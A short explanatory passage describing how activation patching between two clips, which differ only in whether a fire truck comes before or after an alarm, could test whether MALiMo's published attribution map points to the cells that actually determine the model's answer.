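Patching could test MALiMo's published map directly, using two clips that differ only in whether a fire truck comes just before or just after the alarm. A researcher would copy the late-layer values at the bright cells from one clip into the run on the other. If the answer switches, and copying the same number of other cells has little effect, the bright cells carry the information that determines the answer. If the answer switches only after copying the second controller's scales and shifts, the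 network gets the order from the controller, and the map highlights the wrong part of the computation.
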